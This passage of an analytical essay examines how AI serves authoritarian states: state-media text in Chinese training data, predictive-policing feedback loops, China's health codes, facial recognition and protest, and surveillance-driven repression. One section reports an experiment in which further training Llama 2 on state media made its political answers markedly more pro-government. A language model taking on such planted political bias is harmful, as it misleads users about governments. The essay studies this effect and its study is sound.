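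Some answers were worse than refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models and about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. A censorship system that made this mistake could still block every post containing Liu's name, but an official who asked the model why people were mourning him would learn nothing useful.

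Pan told Truex that digital text in simplified Chinese is in some ways already "pre-censored", yet she thinks Chinese models perform very well in many domains. Most of what people ask them has nothing to do with politics. Censored data may therefore do most of its damage on political subjects, where an autocrat most needs accurate answers.

### State media in the training data

Yang and Roberts pointed out that data flows in both directions, so foreign text does not free a language model from Chinese propaganda. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia has 1.3 million. A developer in California who wants a large amount of Chinese text will end up with a lot of text that the Chinese state has approved.

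The fullest evidence comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for runs of words that also appeared in media the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Commercial models had also memorised some of this material. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they supplied the rest 3 to 10 percent of the time, and newer models did so considerably more often.

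An experiment then showed that such text can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an American model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, when they asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time. The figure would have been around half if the documents had made no difference. The effect was smaller in other languages.

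The cause is harder to establish in commercial models, because their training data is secret. Nine human raters compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models that leaned this way. State media is a likely cause, but some Chinese citizens also praise their government sincerely, and their posts would push a model in the same direction. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less press freedom, but this too is only a correlation. Most of the tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and Yang say the findings held when the team repeated the tests for publication.

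This bias may do little harm to a censor. A model whose output favors the Communist Party can still detect posts that insult the Party. The bias would matter more if a ruler used the model to find out what citizens think of him, because its answers might partly reflect his own newspapers. The government knows what those newspapers printed and could have developers filter it out, although its rules on socialist values give them a reason to keep it. But the filter could not identify praise that citizens posted out of fear.

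## Predictive policing and mass surveillance

Farrell's claim that errors grow from one round to the next is easiest to examine in policing, because the police produce much of the data on crime. In the 2022 essay, Farrell and colleagues imagine software that learns from arrest records to identify possible dissidents. They expect the software to repeat officials' existing suspicions of certain groups and keep adding to them.

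### How arrest records can reproduce themselves

In a hypothetical city with two districts, East and West, residents of both break the law equally often, but for some past reason 60 percent of recorded arrests come from East. The police chief divides 100 patrols in proportion to last year's arrests, so East gets 60. Each patrol finds the same number of offenders in either district, so East again accounts for 60 percent of arrests. Each year's figures seem to confirm the previous year's, and the error persists without growing.

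Now suppose that software concentrates the patrols by dividing them in proportion to the square of each district's share. If East had a share s of last year's arrests, this year it will have

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

East's share rises from 60 percent to about 69, then 84, then 96, although its residents' behavior hasn't changed. So when two districts really are alike, a bias grows only if the police respond to it more than proportionally. Such a rule is plausible, because police forces that use PredPol, an American program, send officers each day to the areas where it predicts the most crime.

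Real districts are seldom exactly alike, and even a small true difference in crime can set off the loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) compared a place where a visiting officer finds crime 10 percent of the time with one where the figure is 11 percent. Patrols were divided in proportion to past discoveries, yet in the long run they all went to the second place. Each round slightly raised that place's share of the records, which determined its share of patrols in the next round. In the yearly example, the same difference in crime would turn an even split of patrols into 72 to 28 after ten years.

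Ensign and colleagues then ran their model with figures from two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use suggested that 56.7 percent of the officers should go to the busier one, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the simulations, these reports did not remove the loop, even when they counted as much as the officers' own discoveries. Ensign and colleagues removed it by discarding a larger share of the discoveries from heavily patrolled places. In the first example, the software would keep 40 percent of East's 60 arrests and 60 percent of West's 40, which leaves 24 from each. The chief could also send a few patrols out at random and train the software only on what those patrols find.

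Both remedies assume that officers on patrol record what is there, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail without that assumption. The assumption suits political policing poorly. Private dislike of the ruler, unlike a burglary, has no victim who may call the police. Whether a joke counts as dissent depends on the officer who hears it, and an officer who expects disloyalty in East may arrest someone there for a remark he would ignore in West. Random patrols would not remove that bias. Engineers who knew all the standard corrections could therefore still build the software that Farrell and colleagues describe. But the published evidence here consists of mathematics and simulations of American crime, so it shows how the loop could arise in an autocracy, not that it has arisen in one.

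### Health codes and the choice of threshold

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian's main objection to predictive policing is that police face the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives as censors when they choose the risk score at which to act. With policing, however, a false positive is a harmless person, who may resent being targeted. This problem, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma, does not require a feedback loop. They expect rulers to respond with "threshold whiplash", tightening controls at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening them.

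Their main case is the health code system that China used during the pandemic. It gave each person a colour, typically green, yellow or red, that could bar them from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. Some people received red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest after a run on rural banks. Protests against the lockdowns broke out across the country that November. On 7 December, Beijing announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

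The case illustrates the whiplash better than the dilemma. The Henan officials apparently knew whom they were stopping, so the problem was abuse of the system rather than false positives. Lockdowns would have angered people even if every code had been correct, because a correct red code also keeps a person at home. In the interview with Truex, Pan attributes the backlash to the number of people affected. By late 2022 the lockdowns were disrupting daily life for a large part of the population. She doubts that surveillance would provoke a similar reaction if it harmed only a few people and most others associated it with less street crime.

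Pan also thinks that Chinese officials' incentives already make them willing to tolerate many false positives, even mass internment, to avoid false negatives. Roberts adds that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash and so strengthen the system.

### Ten threats among a million people

The share of flagged people who are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the thing searched for is in the population. Suppose ten people in a million are threats, and a test is right 99 percent of the time for threats and harmless people alike. It flags about ten threats and 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian use these figures to argue that better AI cannot solve the problem, because "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic".

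Better AI can, however, lower the false-positive rate. If the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the test flags about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000, and roughly one flagged person in eleven is a threat. Across China's 1.4 billion people, false alarms would fall from 14 million to 140,000. The police might achieve this without better software by giving everyone who failed the first test a second one that was also 99 percent accurate. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, only 0.01 percent of innocent people would fail both, and the police would still catch nearly all ten threats.

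But two tests trained on the same arrest records would probably make many of the same mistakes. The police would also struggle to measure either error rate, because they would need to know who was harmless, and their main evidence for that might be the same records. A model could predict almost perfectly whom the police would arrest and still miss every opponent of a kind they had never thought to look for. Greater accuracy therefore helps a ruler much more than Anastasopoulos and Lian allow, but only if he can trust the labels the software was trained on.

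They make an exception for facial recognition when the state already has a suspect. Photographs in police files are usually labeled with the right name, and fear of the government doesn't change what the suspect looks like.

### Facial recognition and later protests

The best evidence that such software helps an autocracy comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), whose paper *AI-tocracy* shares its title with the censorship study by Cao, Li and Yue. They matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial-recognition AI. Police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less of the software would therefore be misleading, because those with more would also tend to have more unrest.

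The researchers got around this by using the weather, which the police can't control. Certain conditions make local unrest more likely on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers could then test whether those same conditions led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police's past AI purchases were larger by one standard deviation, a measure of how much places differ. For purchases of AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local government.

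The basic estimate, a reduction of 0.23 with a standard error of 0.12, is imprecise, though some versions with more controls give a clearer result. The police did not buy the software at random, and the contracts do not show how they used it. Beraja and colleagues attribute part of China's coercive capacity to AI, but they do not suggest that AI is the main reason for the country's political stability.

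### Arresting a few and spending less on the rest

A ruler may need little more than this kind of information. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise a protest, and moderates, who might join one. A ruler who cannot tell them apart can keep the moderates content by providing welfare and public services for everyone, which Xu calls co-optation. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

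Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different Chinese counties at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. Xu compared changes in spending between counties that had completed this phase by 2005 and counties that had not. Security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the first group, depending on the method. Welfare spending also grew in the first group, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than in the second. The shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security, so the cost of policing does not explain all of it.

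The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts. Arrests of political activists there rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to other places. The average was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

More arrests do not prove that the police found the right people, for the same reason that East's arrests did not prove it had more crime. Surveillance might have led officials to treat more people as radicals. Xu replies that most of those arrested for online activity had used the internet to mobilise others against the regime, and that the result holds without these arrests. But by 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. The police may already have arrested most dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide, and Xu's data cannot distinguish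 between the two. Much of the first phase consisted of databases and scanners, so its effects are weak evidence about machine learning in particular.

Despite these limits, the two studies support a serious objection to Farrell. A regime may survive by finding the few people who could organise a revolt, without learning what the rest of the public thinks. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), which uses a game-theoretic model of preventive repression, also concludes that new technology may strengthen authoritarian control, even after accounting for how it helps protesters.

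### The people who carry out orders

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes this objection further. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay that Truex quotes, Amodei warns that powerful AI could make a repressive government extremely difficult to reform or overthrow. He argues that autocracies now depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be, but a government that used AI instead would not face those limits.

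Truex asked Roberts and Pan whether AI would make dictatorships permanent. Roberts agreed that governments used to have trouble recruiting, training and monitoring enough people for surveillance, and that machines could reduce their dependence on people with interests of their own. But she expects the same cat-and-mouse game as in online censorship, and eventually a backlash. Pan pointed out that China had pervasive cameras and preventive repression before generative AI, so the technology may change less than people fear. Suppliers could also cut off governments that rely on Chinese or American models.

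These replies are mostly about surveillance, but Amodei's warning also covers the use of force. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion after AI has shown them whom to coerce, and that their henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. His earlier article with Anastasopoulos gives the example of Iran, where street cameras detected women without the compulsory head covering but did not end their defiance, and could not prevent millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

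Software has already replaced some human labour in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. People were still needed to make arrests. Lian's limit would disappear if machines could also make arrests, as Amodei envisions.

Such a ruler would be safer from mutiny, but machines that always obeyed would also deprive him of information. When soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, he learns that support is failing among the people he most depends on.

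### Survival and sound decisions

The evidence from China is mostly about whether the government stays in power, and a government can do that while governing badly. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, but preventing a protest can deprive the central government of information, just as deleting a complaint does. If facial recognition prevents a protest over stolen wages, the workers remain unpaid and Beijing has one fewer way to find out. Xu acknowledges that preventive repression may worsen the dictator's dilemma in the long run, although a government can limit this by hiding the repression.

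Xu found that the number of hospital beds grew about 2.4 percent less in counties with the new cameras than elsewhere, which points to another danger. A ruler who no longer has to keep the moderates content has less reason to ask what they need. He may neglect them deliberately, rather than through the delusion Farrell describes, but he will also be slower to notice when a policy is failing them.

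Farrell's claim about the quality of decisions therefore still stands, but these studies add to the doubts about his prediction of instability. The health codes recorded where people had been, but not how much longer they would tolerate the lockdowns. Beijing abandoned the policy after nearly three years, and the party remained in power.
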